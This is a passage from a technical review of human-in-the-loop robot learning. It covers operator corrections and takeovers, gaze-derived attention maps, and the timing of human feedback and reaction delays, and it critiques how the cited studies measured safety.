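Robot arms have produced much stronger results. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained one or two arms on a workbench with a system called HIL-SERL. Unlike H-DSAC, it uses a task reward, which it learns from examples:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the completed task and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier trained on them gives a reward when it detects success and nothing otherwise.
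2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and the recordings go into a demonstration memory.
3. The arm practises by itself. When it gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from, the operator corrects it with a 3D mouse.
4. The corrections go into both the demonstration memory and a second memory for practice. The arm's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its examples from each memory.

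Off-policy learning makes this mixture possible because the algorithm can estimate the value of an action whether a person or the policy chose it. It therefore doesn't favor a clumsy correction just because a person made it. If the arm finds a quicker way to seat a memory module, the algorithm scores that higher, whereas HG-DAgger would keep copying the clumsy correction.

Discounting also trains the arm to finish tasks faster. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 for success is worth 0.37 at the start if the arm succeeds after 100 steps and 0.61 if it succeeds after 50.

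Rewards earned under human control can also distort this policy's training. Luo and colleagues advise operators against long corrections that end in success, because these make the value estimates too optimistic and training unstable. Short, specific corrections worked better. The share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero in the tasks for which they plot it.

The table shows five of the twelve individual tasks, with 100 test trials for each method:

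| Task | Training time | Success: HG-DAgger | Success: HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt: HG-DAgger | Seconds per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mount the top panel of a shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a panel to a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
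| Thread a timing belt over pulleys with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of all twelve tasks. HG-DAgger, the baseline on ten of them, averaged 54% success with the same number of practice runs and a similar amount of human correction. The other two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, are too fast for a person to correct, so the baseline was plain imitation.

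Human corrections improved results on some tasks but not on others. Trained without corrections, but with 200 demonstrations to compensate, the same algorithm never completed the dashboard task, inserted the memory module in 48% of trials, and flipped the object every time. A person's help seems to matter most when the arm has to keep adjusting to what it touches, and less when one well-practised movement is enough.

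The conditions were favourable, since the researchers varied the starting positions only modestly and did not test the arms in unstructured surroundings. Even 100 successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of a few per cent.

For tasks involving contact, the system had a safeguard besides the operator that needed no human judgement. An impedance controller made the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position, and a limiter capped the distance to that target. If the spring had a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the cap were one centimetre, the spring could pull with at most 10 newtons, whatever the policy commanded. This works like a simple safety filter on force. In the whipping and flipping tasks, the policy commanded forces directly instead.

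### When every correction counts as good

HIL-SERL trains a separate small policy for each task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used corrections to train a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the method, RECAP, and test it on a two-armed robot that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso.

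The robot first attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert can take over by remote control. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that will fail. Comparing its predictions before and after a stretch of movement gives the advantage, which measures how much better or worse that stretch went than expected.

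If the network predicts 400 remaining steps and then, 50 steps later, predicts 320, the robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the later prediction were 380, the advantage would be −30. RECAP labels actions above a chosen threshold "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". It trains the policy to imitate all the actions with their labels, then gives it the positive label when the robot is working. The movements that led to a takeover therefore stay in the training data as examples of what to avoid, whereas HG-DAgger leaves them out.

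Actions taken by the expert always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. The value function measures little besides time, so pulling an arm back from a cup that is about to tip over would often look like a setback. Without this rule, training could label that careful movement as bad. But the rule also gives bad corrections a positive label. Amin and colleagues call the rule reasonable if experts always correct well, and acknowledge elsewhere that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. When the robot acts by itself, a hasty movement that happens to succeed is likely to get a positive label too.

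*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot for shops, using a model that separates perception from control. Like RECAP, it treats human corrections as positive regardless of their estimated advantage.

In each of two rounds of box assembly, the robot made 600 attempts by itself and 360 with an expert. At ten minutes per attempt, that would be 160 hours of robot time per round, compared with one to six hours per task for HIL-SERL. Boxes finished per hour dropped after the first round and doubled after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. On espresso and varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled output per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task.

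It is unclear how much of this is due to the corrections, because none of the comparisons removes them from a task that used them. In two other experiments, which used no corrections, folding T-shirts and shorts became 50% faster over two rounds of 300 attempts, and a policy that often left a shirt's collar facing down learned to fold it correctly in 97% of attempts. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. Practice then improves speed and finer details.

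The company also states that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory uses for real packaging. These runs show endurance, but the company does not report how many attempts, failures or dangerous moments they involved, so they cannot be compared with the measured success rates.

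### Practising the crash in a copy of the car park

In *ParkingWorld*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) let failures happen in a simulator and asked for corrections afterwards, whereas supervisors in the work on arms and the campus vehicle had to prevent failures as they happened. They scanned real car parks with a handheld device and rebuilt them by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that can be rendered from any viewpoint. The simulated car receives nearly the same images as a real car's cameras would capture.

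Training starts with a policy that has already learned to park through reinforcement learning. The simulator saves its state at the start of each attempt and whenever the operator hands control back. If the policy then collides, leaves the area or runs out of time, the simulator returns to the saved state and the operator shows how to park from there. The operator can try again if the demonstration fails, and only corrections that end with a parked car enter the training data. The algorithm draws its examples in pairs, each with one step from a failed attempt and one from its correction.

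The car has actually hit the pillar, so it would not have stopped by itself, whereas a live takeover leaves that uncertain. The procedure would be impossible on a real car because nobody can undo the collision.

The policy still maximises a single total reward, in which parking adds 50 points, a collision subtracts 50 and running out of time subtracts 3. Ignoring discounting and the smaller per-step rewards, a manoeuvre that ends in either parking or a collision has a higher expected reward than a timeout if the chance of collision is below 53%.

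Yu and colleagues tested their policy on a real car, a Changan CS55, but did not train it on the road. The policy used images from four cameras to propose a short path, which a conventional controller followed. ParkingHIL, one of the comparison methods, stores experience the same way HIL-SERL does.

| Method | Simulator, 200 runs: parked | Simulator: collided | Real car, 20 runs: parked | Real car: near-collisions |
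|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid A* (rule-based path search) | 55.5% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Starting policy, without corrections | 68.5% | 22% | 55% | 15% |
| ParkingHIL | 72% | 19% | 65% | 10% |
| ParkingWorld | 88% | 4% | 80% | 5% |

Pairing failures with their corrections clearly helped in the simulator, where it cut collisions from 38 with ParkingHIL to 8. It also did better on the real car, with 16 successes to ParkingHIL's 13 and one near-collision to ParkingHIL's two, but differences this small could easily be chance. ParkingHIL's poor results are consistent with the original system's perfect scores, because parking from camera images across five car parks is a different problem from fitting parts on a bench.

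As training with human corrections continued, the policy's performance peaked and then declined, though it stayed above its starting level. Yu and colleagues suspect the decline came from using a mouse and keyboard, which produced jerky corrections that the policy began to copy too closely.

### What counted as safety

These studies all present human takeovers as a way to make learning safer or to avoid costly failures, yet they recorded very different things on the physical machine:

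| System | Supervisor during training | Main results on the real machine | Record of harm on the real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | Driver with steering wheel and pedals | Takeover rate and completed routes | None |
| HIL-SERL | Operator with a 3D mouse | Success, time per attempt and share of steps corrected | No separate count in the main results |
| RECAP | Expert with remote control | Success and completed tasks per hour | Spills and drops count as failures |
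| ParkingWorld | Operator with mouse and keyboard, in simulation only | Success, timeouts and gear changes | Near-collisions noted by the driver |

Only ParkingWorld reports dangerous events separately, and the driver judged them by the distance to surrounding obstacles. In the espresso task, RECAP counts a spilled coffee or a dropped filter holder as a failure, but also a drink that takes longer than 200 seconds. A 10% failure rate could therefore reflect slow work or spilled hot coffee. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues write that training went ahead "without damaging these delicate components" and that the computer started up after the arm had assembled it. The working computer is reassuring, but it does not show how hard the arm pressed during assembly.

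The takeover rate cannot fill this gap because it counts freeing a stuck arm the same as stopping it from hitting a hand. In HIL-SERL, many corrections only showed the arm a solution, so their decline measures skill at least as much as safety. H-DSAC's takeovers probably include more emergencies, but the paper does not separate them from corrections for unsteady speed.

Researchers could have kept better records with the equipment they had. The campus vehicle measured its distance to surrounding obstacles ten times a second, so they could have calculated how close it came to a pedestrian in each minute of training. Some of the arms had force sensors, whose peak readings would have shown how often a movement came close to breaking something. A supervisor could also have marked each takeover as preventing harm or merely helping. Even the brief test of HG-DAgger on a real car in 2018 included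 such counts.

The rule-based search in the ParkingWorld tests has the lowest success rate of the four methods in the table but also the fewest collisions, because it parks only when it finds a clear path and otherwise gives up. ParkingWorld is the more useful parking system, but it collided eight times in 200 simulated runs, which would be far too often in a car park with people in it.

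## Guiding a policy with where people look

A takeover shows what a supervisor did but not what in the scene prompted it. If someone steers the delivery robot away from a bus stop, they may have reacted to the queue, to a child stepping out of it or to a wet kerb. Eye movements can narrow this down, because people usually look at an object just before they act on it. Researchers therefore record where people look and train policies to rely on the same parts of the camera image.

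### From eye movements to an attention map

An eye tracker films a person's eyes to work out where on a screen or in a virtual scene they are looking. In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded where four people looked while playing 20 Atari games, taking 1,000 samples per second. They recalibrated the tracker before every session, and its average error by the end of a session was 0.4 degrees of visual angle, about half a centimetre on their screen.

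People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at. Researchers therefore represent each gaze point as a round blob that fades outwards, usually with a spread of about one degree of visual angle, and combine the blobs from neighbouring video frames into an attention map. In *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, a study of simulated driving, Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019) built each map from the 25 gaze points within half a second before or after a frame, then scaled the map so that its values added up to 1.

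The next step is to train a network to predict the gaze map from camera images, so that nobody has to wear an eye tracker. Makrigiorgos and colleagues trained one on 2.7 hours of driving in virtual reality. On new drives, the predicted maps had a correlation of 0.79 with the real ones. The correlation was slightly lower when they included time spent waiting at traffic lights, when drivers have less reason to watch the road.

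The ways of using a map differ in whether the machine still needs one once it is running:

| Use of the map | Gaze during training | Gaze while the machine runs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra input channel, or a second branch of the network | Yes | Yes, predicted |
| Mask on the image | Yes | Yes, predicted |
| Rule for which features to drop | Yes | Yes, predicted |
| Auxiliary loss | Yes | No |
| Weights on pedestrians in a graph | Yes | Yes, predicted |
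| Pointing at an object | No, people mark the targets by hand | Yes, from a person wearing glasses |

### Inputs, masks and dropout

The simplest method adds the predicted gaze map to the policy's input as an extra channel beside the image's red, green and blue. Masking goes further by multiplying each pixel's brightness by the map. This blacks out whatever people would be unlikely to look at, or only darkens it if the mask is softer.

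Makrigiorgos and colleagues compared several of these inputs. They trained policies to imitate an automated driver's steering, throttle and braking in the CARLA simulator, so people supplied the gaze data but not the driving.

| What the policy received | Average error in predicted controls |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.0153 |
| Image darkened outside the predicted gaze | 0.0162 |
| Image blacked out outside the predicted gaze | 0.0168 |
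| Image masked with the same average gaze map every time | 0.0385 |
| Full image in one branch, blacked-out image in another | 0.0114 |

Blacking out the image outside the predicted maps did little harm, so the maps must have kept most of what the task required. But masking alone did not improve on the full image. Only the two-branch version did, reducing the error by 25.5%.

That version also had a larger network, which may explain part of the gain. Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, tested this possibility on AGIL, an earlier two-branch method for Atari games. They replaced its gaze-masked image with a second copy of the ordinary image, and the two-branch network still outperformed the single-branch one. Makrigiorgos and colleagues ran no such comparison. They also measured errors only on recorded frames and never tested their policies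 by having them drive the car.

On a road, a mask also has the disadvantage that the policy can't recover what the mask wrongly hides. If the prediction network overlooks a cyclist, the policy receives black pixels where the cyclist is and can't react.

Gaze can also control dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any one. Gaze-modulated dropout switches off units less often if they process areas near the predicted gaze. It does not enlarge the network, but Saran and Short note that it still requires a gaze map at run time. In their Atari tests, it did worse on average than the auxiliary loss they proposed.

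### Penalising a policy for ignoring what people looked at

An auxiliary loss is a second training objective added to the main one. Divide the image into patches, and write G_j for the share of human gaze that falls on patch j and S_j for the share of the policy's own attention there. Depending on the network, S comes from explicit attention weights or from how strongly its units respond to each patch. The gaze loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

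L_gaze = Σ_j G_j · ln(G_j / S_j)

Training then minimises

L = L_task + α · L_gaze,

where L_task is the usual loss for imitation or reinforcement learning and α sets how much gaze counts. Saran and Short also multiply L_task by 1 − α.

Suppose the delivery robot's image has four patches, showing a child, the pavement ahead, a shop window and the sky. A person's gaze falls on them in shares of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. If the policy's attention is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the gaze loss is 0.6 · ln 6 + 0.4 · ln 1.33, or about 1.19. If some attention shifts from the shop window to the child, making the shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.36.

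The window and the sky add nothing to the sum because the person didn't look at them. Saran and Short chose this form so that the network could keep using things people notice without looking at them directly. But the shares of attention must add up to 1, so any attention to the window leaves less for the child and the pavement. The loss therefore discourages the policy from using the rest of the image but doesn't prevent it, as a mask would.

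With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, the gaze loss improved ordinary imitation by an average of 95% across the 20 Atari games, compared with 10% for AGIL. Saran and Short also added the gaze loss to T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations using the Bradley–Terry formula. The average gain was 390%, but the standard error was about 200 percentage points, so a few games probably account for much of the gain. Performance did not improve in five of the 20 games.

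In another experiment, they printed the player's previous action on the screen, which can lead a network to learn to repeat that action instead of responding to the game. Scores fell by 48% without the gaze loss and by 34% with it, so gaze reduced the confusion but did not remove it. Gaze would probably not have helped the simulated feeding robot described earlier, because its reward network used the right objects, the spoon and the mouth, but the wrong measurement of them.

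### AEGIS: reinforcement learning with drivers' gaze

The most detailed driving study is *AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Twenty people drove in the CARLA simulator with a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals, for about five minutes in each of six scenarios. They followed a car that could brake abruptly, turned left across traffic that did not give way, and faced four situations where other vehicles hid a pedestrian or an oncoming car. This produced 600 minutes of driving and 1.2 million frames.

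A network learned to predict the drivers' attention maps, and the maps then guided a policy through the gaze loss, with α set to 0.05. The guidance applied only during the first 500 steps of reinforcement learning, after which the policy could adjust its attention freely. The policy controlled only the throttle and brake, and its input was a simulator image with every pixel correctly labelled by object type.

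For the first two scenarios, Zhuang and colleagues trained five policies per method in one simulated town and tested them in another. A success meant reaching the destination without a collision.

| Scenario and town | With gaze loss | Same network without it | Imitation of the drivers, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, training town | 64% | 35% | 69% |
| Car following, new town | 62% | 18% | 46% |
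| Left turn, training town | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Left turn, new town | 65% | 33% | 23% |

All three methods did about equally well on the left turn in the town where they had trained, but only the policies trained with the gaze loss kept most of their performance in the new town. Zhuang and colleagues found that an unguided policy had based its turn on the pavement at the side of the road, which was a usable cue only in the training town, while the guided policy attended to the oncoming car.

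Success rates varied widely among the five policies. For car following in the new town, the average was 62% with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, so some policies must have succeeded nearly every time and others hardly ever.

In the four scenarios with hidden road users, policies trained with the gaze loss succeeded in 75% of tests on average, compared with 56% without it. The average was still 72% when the human gaze maps were replaced with machine-generated class activation maps, which highlight the image areas that most influenced a network's output, but it fell to 51% with random maps. Most of the benefit thus came from having a sensible map, and the main practical advantage of human gaze was shorter training, since the activation maps roughly doubled training time.

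### Weighting the people in a crowd

A robot moving through a crowd has to decide whose movements matter. Distance is a poor guide, because someone walking close behind the robot may matter less than someone further away who is about to cross its path. In *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) used human gaze rather than distance to learn how much weight to give each person.

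They represented the robot and the pedestrians as nodes in a graph. The robot's node combines the information from all the nodes in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. With nine pedestrians, equal weights would give each of them and the robot 0.1. To find better weights, the researchers tracked the eyes of people who steered a simulated robot by joystick while viewing the crowd from above. About 1,700 examples were enough to train a network that predicts the weights from everyone's position and velocity. The network runs on the robot and needs no eye tracker.

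In simulations based on recordings of five real crowds, the robot reached its goal in 73.5% of trials with gaze-trained weights, 70.0% with equal weights and 66.5% with weights based on distance. SARL, an earlier method without the graph, reached 62.1%. The paper's main claim is an 18.4% improvement over SARL, but about two thirds of that gain remains when the graph uses equal weights. Gaze helped mainly in two of the crowds, including the densest, with about 30 people in view. There it raised success from 38.7% to 45.3%, so the robot still failed in more than half the trials. When the robot arrived, it took slightly longer than with equal weights (11.2 seconds compared with 10.6).

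### Robot arms and a humanoid in 2026

More recently, Pani and Yang (2026) applied the auxiliary loss to vision-language-action models in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, without collecting any gaze data for training. They used a network that others had developed for first-person video to predict where people would look in existing robot recordings. To check these predictions, they tracked the eyes of people watching simulation videos. The 64 image patches that people looked at most and the 64 that the network ranked highest overlapped by 82%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.

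On a set of simulated tasks, average success rose from 82.0% to 90.8% with a gaze loss weight of 0.001. A weight of 0.01 left success at 82.2%, and a weight of 10 cut it to 41.6%. A policy that has to copy human gaze closely seems to lose information it needs. On a real robot, success rose from 32% to 44% for placing a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for doing the same with several cups.

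In *Gaze2Act*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual arrangement by using live gaze to tell a robot which object to handle. For training, they marked the targets in recordings by hand. At run time, a person wears eye-tracking glasses, and software finds the object they are looking at in the robot's camera image and outlines it for the policy. On a real humanoid robot, this worked very well when objects were hard to tell apart in words. In a task with similar pieces of bread, the robot chose the intended one in 98% of 50 trials, compared with 28 to 40% for three language-based methods. With cups, however, the best language-based method was slightly more accurate, at 96% compared with 92%.

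The person selects an object by looking at it and giving a voice command. The software then tracks that object until the next command, so the robot does not follow every glance.

### What a gaze map leaves out

People often use things they aren't looking at. Drivers can keep to their lane while watching a junction, and Saran and Short point out that people also act on objects they remember. Gaze is therefore evidence of what matters, but it is weak evidence for ruling anything out. This is a strong objection to masks, but a weaker one to a gaze loss with a small weight.

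An eye tracker also doesn't record whether someone took in what they were looking at. Gaze can be on the wrong object at the critical moment, too. In a game example from Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, the player is looking at a red car a fifth of a second before a pink car hits their character, which is too little time for an eye movement. A policy trained on that frame would learn to attend to the red car. To reduce such cases, the researchers let players advance the games frame by frame, which a person driving a real vehicle can't do.

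Some glances have nothing to do with the task. One AEGIS participant looked mostly at a roadside fence, while another, in a similar scene, watched the car in front. Training one network on everyone's gaze averages out such habits, but it would also average out a skilled driver's habit of checking somewhere the others never look. Gaze from raters may also be a poor substitute for gaze from drivers. Zhuang and colleagues cite evidence that people look at different things when they watch a driving video than when they drive.

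Even a perfect map of where people look doesn't show why they look there. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the three pedestrians with the highest weights were two the operator was avoiding and one the operator was following. The same kind of attention led to opposite actions, so the policy has to learn from another source whether to avoid or follow a pedestrian.

The main reply to these objections is that gaze takes little extra work to collect. Zhang and colleagues noted in their 2019 survey that researchers can record it during demonstrations, and suggested also recording it while people evaluate a policy, since it might reveal what a rating was based on. After its 600 minutes of recorded driving, AEGIS needed no further human work during reinforcement learning, whereas training on takeovers needs a supervisor throughout. However, motion sickness from the headsets limited how long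 and varied the AEGIS recordings could be. The reply is convincing for using gaze to supplement other feedback, especially with a small weight that lets the policy overrule it, but not for using gaze as the only evidence of what a person wanted.

### Evidence on safety violations

None of these studies sets a threshold on a safety cost for the policy, and none shows fewer safety violations on a real machine. Most measure game scores, completed tasks or errors in predicted controls. Better aim could still improve safety indirectly, for instance if a care robot has to pick the right medicine bottle.

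AEGIS comes closest to showing a safety benefit. When following a car in the new town, the guided policies travelled almost four times as far without an incident as the unguided ones. Their average time to collision (the time the car would take to hit the nearest vehicle at current speeds) was also longer, at 2.4 seconds compared with 2.1. On the left turn the differences were small. These results suggest safer driving in the simulator, but the success rates don't distinguish crashes from harmless failures, such as stopping at the junction and never completing the turn. Chen and colleagues' success rates have the same limitation, because a trial can end in a collision or by running out of time.

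Zhuang and colleagues also showed videos of the policies to 80 people, who ranked the guided policy highest for safety and reliability. The videos displayed the policy's attention along with its driving, so the ranking measures how confident people felt, and they may feel more confident in a car that appears to look where they would, even if it is no safer. In one recorded failure, the guided car's attention stayed on the corner of a bend while it ran into the vehicle ahead. A direct test of safety would be to train policies with and without the gaze loss under the same cost threshold, then count their collisions at similar rates of task completion.

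## Delay between an action and the human response

A vehicle or robot keeps acting while a person judges what it just did. When the person gives praise or blame, the delay makes it unclear which action they meant. When the person needs to take over, the machine keeps moving towards the hazard until they respond. A label on a recorded drive may arrive days later. The rater can still find the exact moment of a mistake, but the policy may have changed by then.

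### Which action was the praise for?

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method that learns from praise and blame alone. A person watches the machine and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. TAMER trains a model, Ĥ(s, a), to predict the feedback for action a in state s, and the machine takes the action with the highest prediction. The machine doesn't plan ahead, because the person is supposed to have already considered the long-term effects.

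People could respond to each action separately in the puzzle game Tetris, where the machine acted less than once a second. In Mountain Car, a simulated car that rocks back and forth between two hills to gain momentum acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken its next action before anyone could press a key to respond to the last one.

TAMER therefore divides each signal among several earlier steps. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. If a step began b seconds before the signal and ended e seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the person was responding to that step:

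credit = ∫ₑᵇ f(x) dx.

Suppose the delivery robot acts every 0.1 seconds and the supervisor's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the typical human range according to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021). The delay's probability density is then 1/0.6 per second, so each of the six steps between 0.8 and 0.2 seconds before the signal gets a credit of 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Steps in the last 0.2 seconds get no credit, since Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds that fast.

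Training compares the signal h with the credit-weighted sum of the predictions for these steps:

error = h − Σ cᵢ · Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

If only one of the six actions was bad, the other five also receive blame. This error averages out with repetition, because harmless actions also occur shortly before praise, while the bad one mostly occurs before blame.

In the Mountain Car task, Knox and Stone assumed that feedback came 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after an action, with every delay in that range equally likely. Nineteen people each trained a car, and over 20 attempts these cars accumulated more reward on average than two conventional learning agents. Cars trained by the five least successful people did somewhat worse than the better of those agents. Matching feedback to approximately the right actions was therefore enough for a simple task with an attentive trainer.

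### Waiting to see what happens

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the original linear model with a neural network that could learn from screen images. They also changed the loss so that each earlier step is compared with the signal separately:

loss = w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where w is the step's credit. The prediction that minimises this loss is the credit-weighted average of all the signals the action has received. If slowing down has collected a total credit of 9 from praise (+1) and 3 from blame (−1), its predicted feedback is (9 − 3)/12, or 0.5.

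The method also stores every signal and reuses it many times, which helps because people responded only about once every 25 steps. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and six of the nine agents scored higher than their trainers.

A smaller comparison showed how much the assumed delay matters. Warnell and colleagues first spread the credit evenly over delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds. With another eight people, they used a distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, which peaks within the first second. The even spread worked better, probably because trainers waited for the pins to fall before judging the throw. Their feedback typically came two to four seconds after the relevant action. The even spread puts 54% of the credit in that period, while the narrower distribution puts at most about 1% there.

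The right delay therefore depends on both how fast people react and when the consequences become visible. A supervisor who sees the delivery robot cut in front of a cyclist may wait to see whether the cyclist has to brake. A narrow window would then apply the negative feedback to whatever the robot did during the wait. A wide window avoids this error but dilutes the signal by spreading it over more steps. In Bowling, which ran at about 20 steps per second, each signal was spread over about 74 steps.

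### Late, missing and discontinued feedback

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested what happens when feedback is late, sometimes missing, or stops altogether. Their method trains two networks, one to predict human feedback (H) and one to predict the long-term task reward (Q). The machine chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · H(s, a).

The weight α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps and the task reward gradually takes over.

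Scripts gave the feedback in place of a person in two small grid worlds, a maze and a taxi task. When feedback in the maze was immediate, simply adding it to the task reward made learning faster than using the task reward alone. This advantage disappeared when feedback came up to two steps late. DQN-TAMER was the most robust of the four methods. After feedback stopped at the 30th attempt, DQN-TAMER kept improving, whereas Deep TAMER stagnated because it learned only from feedback.

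These delays were short. For a policy that acts ten times a second, two steps last 0.2 seconds, the shortest delay TAMER considers. Poole and Lee also doubt that feedback computed from the distance to the goal represents real people, who tend to be generous and whose standards change. Arakawa and colleagues instead had a person train a small robot car through facial expressions, about 15% of which the software misread. They report that the car learned to navigate a maze, but they show this in a video and give no measurements.

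COACH, a method that Poole and Lee review, applies each feedback signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier and, more weakly, to the actions before that. People used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours, such as following, within two minutes.

*GUIDE* (2024) simplifies the timing further by assuming one constant delay. People rate a machine continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. *GUIDE* acknowledges that published estimates of the delay disagree. If a person's actual delay varies by half a second either way, the ratings for a policy that acts ten times a second are up to five steps off. This hardly matters while the rating changes slowly, but it does when a hazard appears suddenly. The error can also persist after the person leaves because, as *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) explains, GUIDE trains a reward model on the stored ratings and then uses it to guide the policy.

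### From hazard to takeover

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and the supervisor needs one second to react to a hazard. The car covers 20 metres in that time, and a policy running at 10 Hz takes ten more actions. Proxy Value Propagation, which treats uninterrupted driving as approved, would give all ten a good score. HG-DAgger does not train on them, but the corrections it learns from begin 20 metres too late.

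One second is an optimistic assumption for many drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies on drivers taking back control from an automated car, found the following range:

| Average takeover time | Seconds | Distance at 20 m/s | Actions at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest study | 0.69 | 14 m | 7 |
| Mean across studies | 2.72 | 54 m | 27 |
| Slowest study | 19.79 | 396 m | 198 |

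These are averages for whole studies, so individual drivers' times vary even more. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, where the average time by manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Age, traffic, urgency and whatever else the driver is doing affect the time, and results from simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars.

Many of these experiments prompted the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. A supervisor training a policy usually gets no such warning and has to notice the hazard first. The figures are therefore a better guide to how widely takeover times vary than to how quickly a supervisor would respond.

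### Operators at a distance

*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) distinguishes the time camera images take to reach a remote operator's screen from the time between the operator's command and the vehicle's movement. Many studies measure only the first delay, which leaves out the vehicle's response time.

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a test of remote driving over a mobile network. The delay from the network and the steering system was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds, and the researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. In 750 milliseconds, a vehicle travels about 4 metres at 20 km/h and 15 metres at 72 km/h. Video delay and the operator's reaction time add to the 750 milliseconds.

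Occasional long delays are a greater problem than the average delay. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) cites measurements on commercial 5G networks in which the slowest transmissions varied considerably. A training method that always shifts the operator's signal back by the same amount would assign it to the wrong moment whenever the network is slow. Time stamps on every video frame and command would account for the network delay, leaving only the human delay to estimate.

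These measurements describe the connection, not the remote person's reaction time. Remote operators often don't take over in an emergency. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a procedure in which the vehicle alerts the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator then connects, assesses the situation and takes control. This works only if the vehicle detects the problem, so it cannot replace a supervisor who watches for mistakes the policy doesn't detect.

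### A takeover may answer more than one action

Shifting the time of a takeover back by the reaction time assumes that a single action prompted it. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that this assumption did not fit data from real interventions. Relative to the best available action, the policy's action was about as good when the person stepped in as when they did not. Interventions followed steps in which progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed.

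Suppose a delivery robot shuffles back and forth in front of a kerb, and after ten seconds the supervisor loses patience and takes over. No single movement was much worse than the alternatives. It would be a mistake to blame only the last action, or even the last second, because the supervisor was reacting to the lack of progress over the whole ten seconds. Emergency takeovers at speed may follow a different pattern, since the supervisor has no time to watch progress stall.

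People also delay on purpose, such as when they let a robot fail in a recoverable way before taking control. In the log, this looks the same as a slow reaction. *MILE* (2025) models when people intervene, but it can't represent this kind of delay because it uses only the current state.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the delay as a tolerance for accumulated error. A distracted supervisor has a higher threshold than an attentive one, and so responds only to critical errors or not at all. If each step adds an error of 0.1, a supervisor with a threshold of 0.3 intervenes after three steps and one with a threshold of 1.5 after fifteen. If each step adds 0.5, the supervisor with the higher threshold intervenes after three. The delay therefore depends on the size of the mistake, and the timing of takeovers needs the most correction when mistakes are small and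 persistent.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Research on TAMER provides related but less direct evidence. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note that several studies found people gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later.

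As with takeovers, the decline may reflect satisfaction as much as fatigue. Most people who trained Knox and Stone's Tetris agents stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better. TAMER skips the update when there is no signal, rather than treating silence as approval, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. None of this evidence measures how many hazards a tired supervisor misses.

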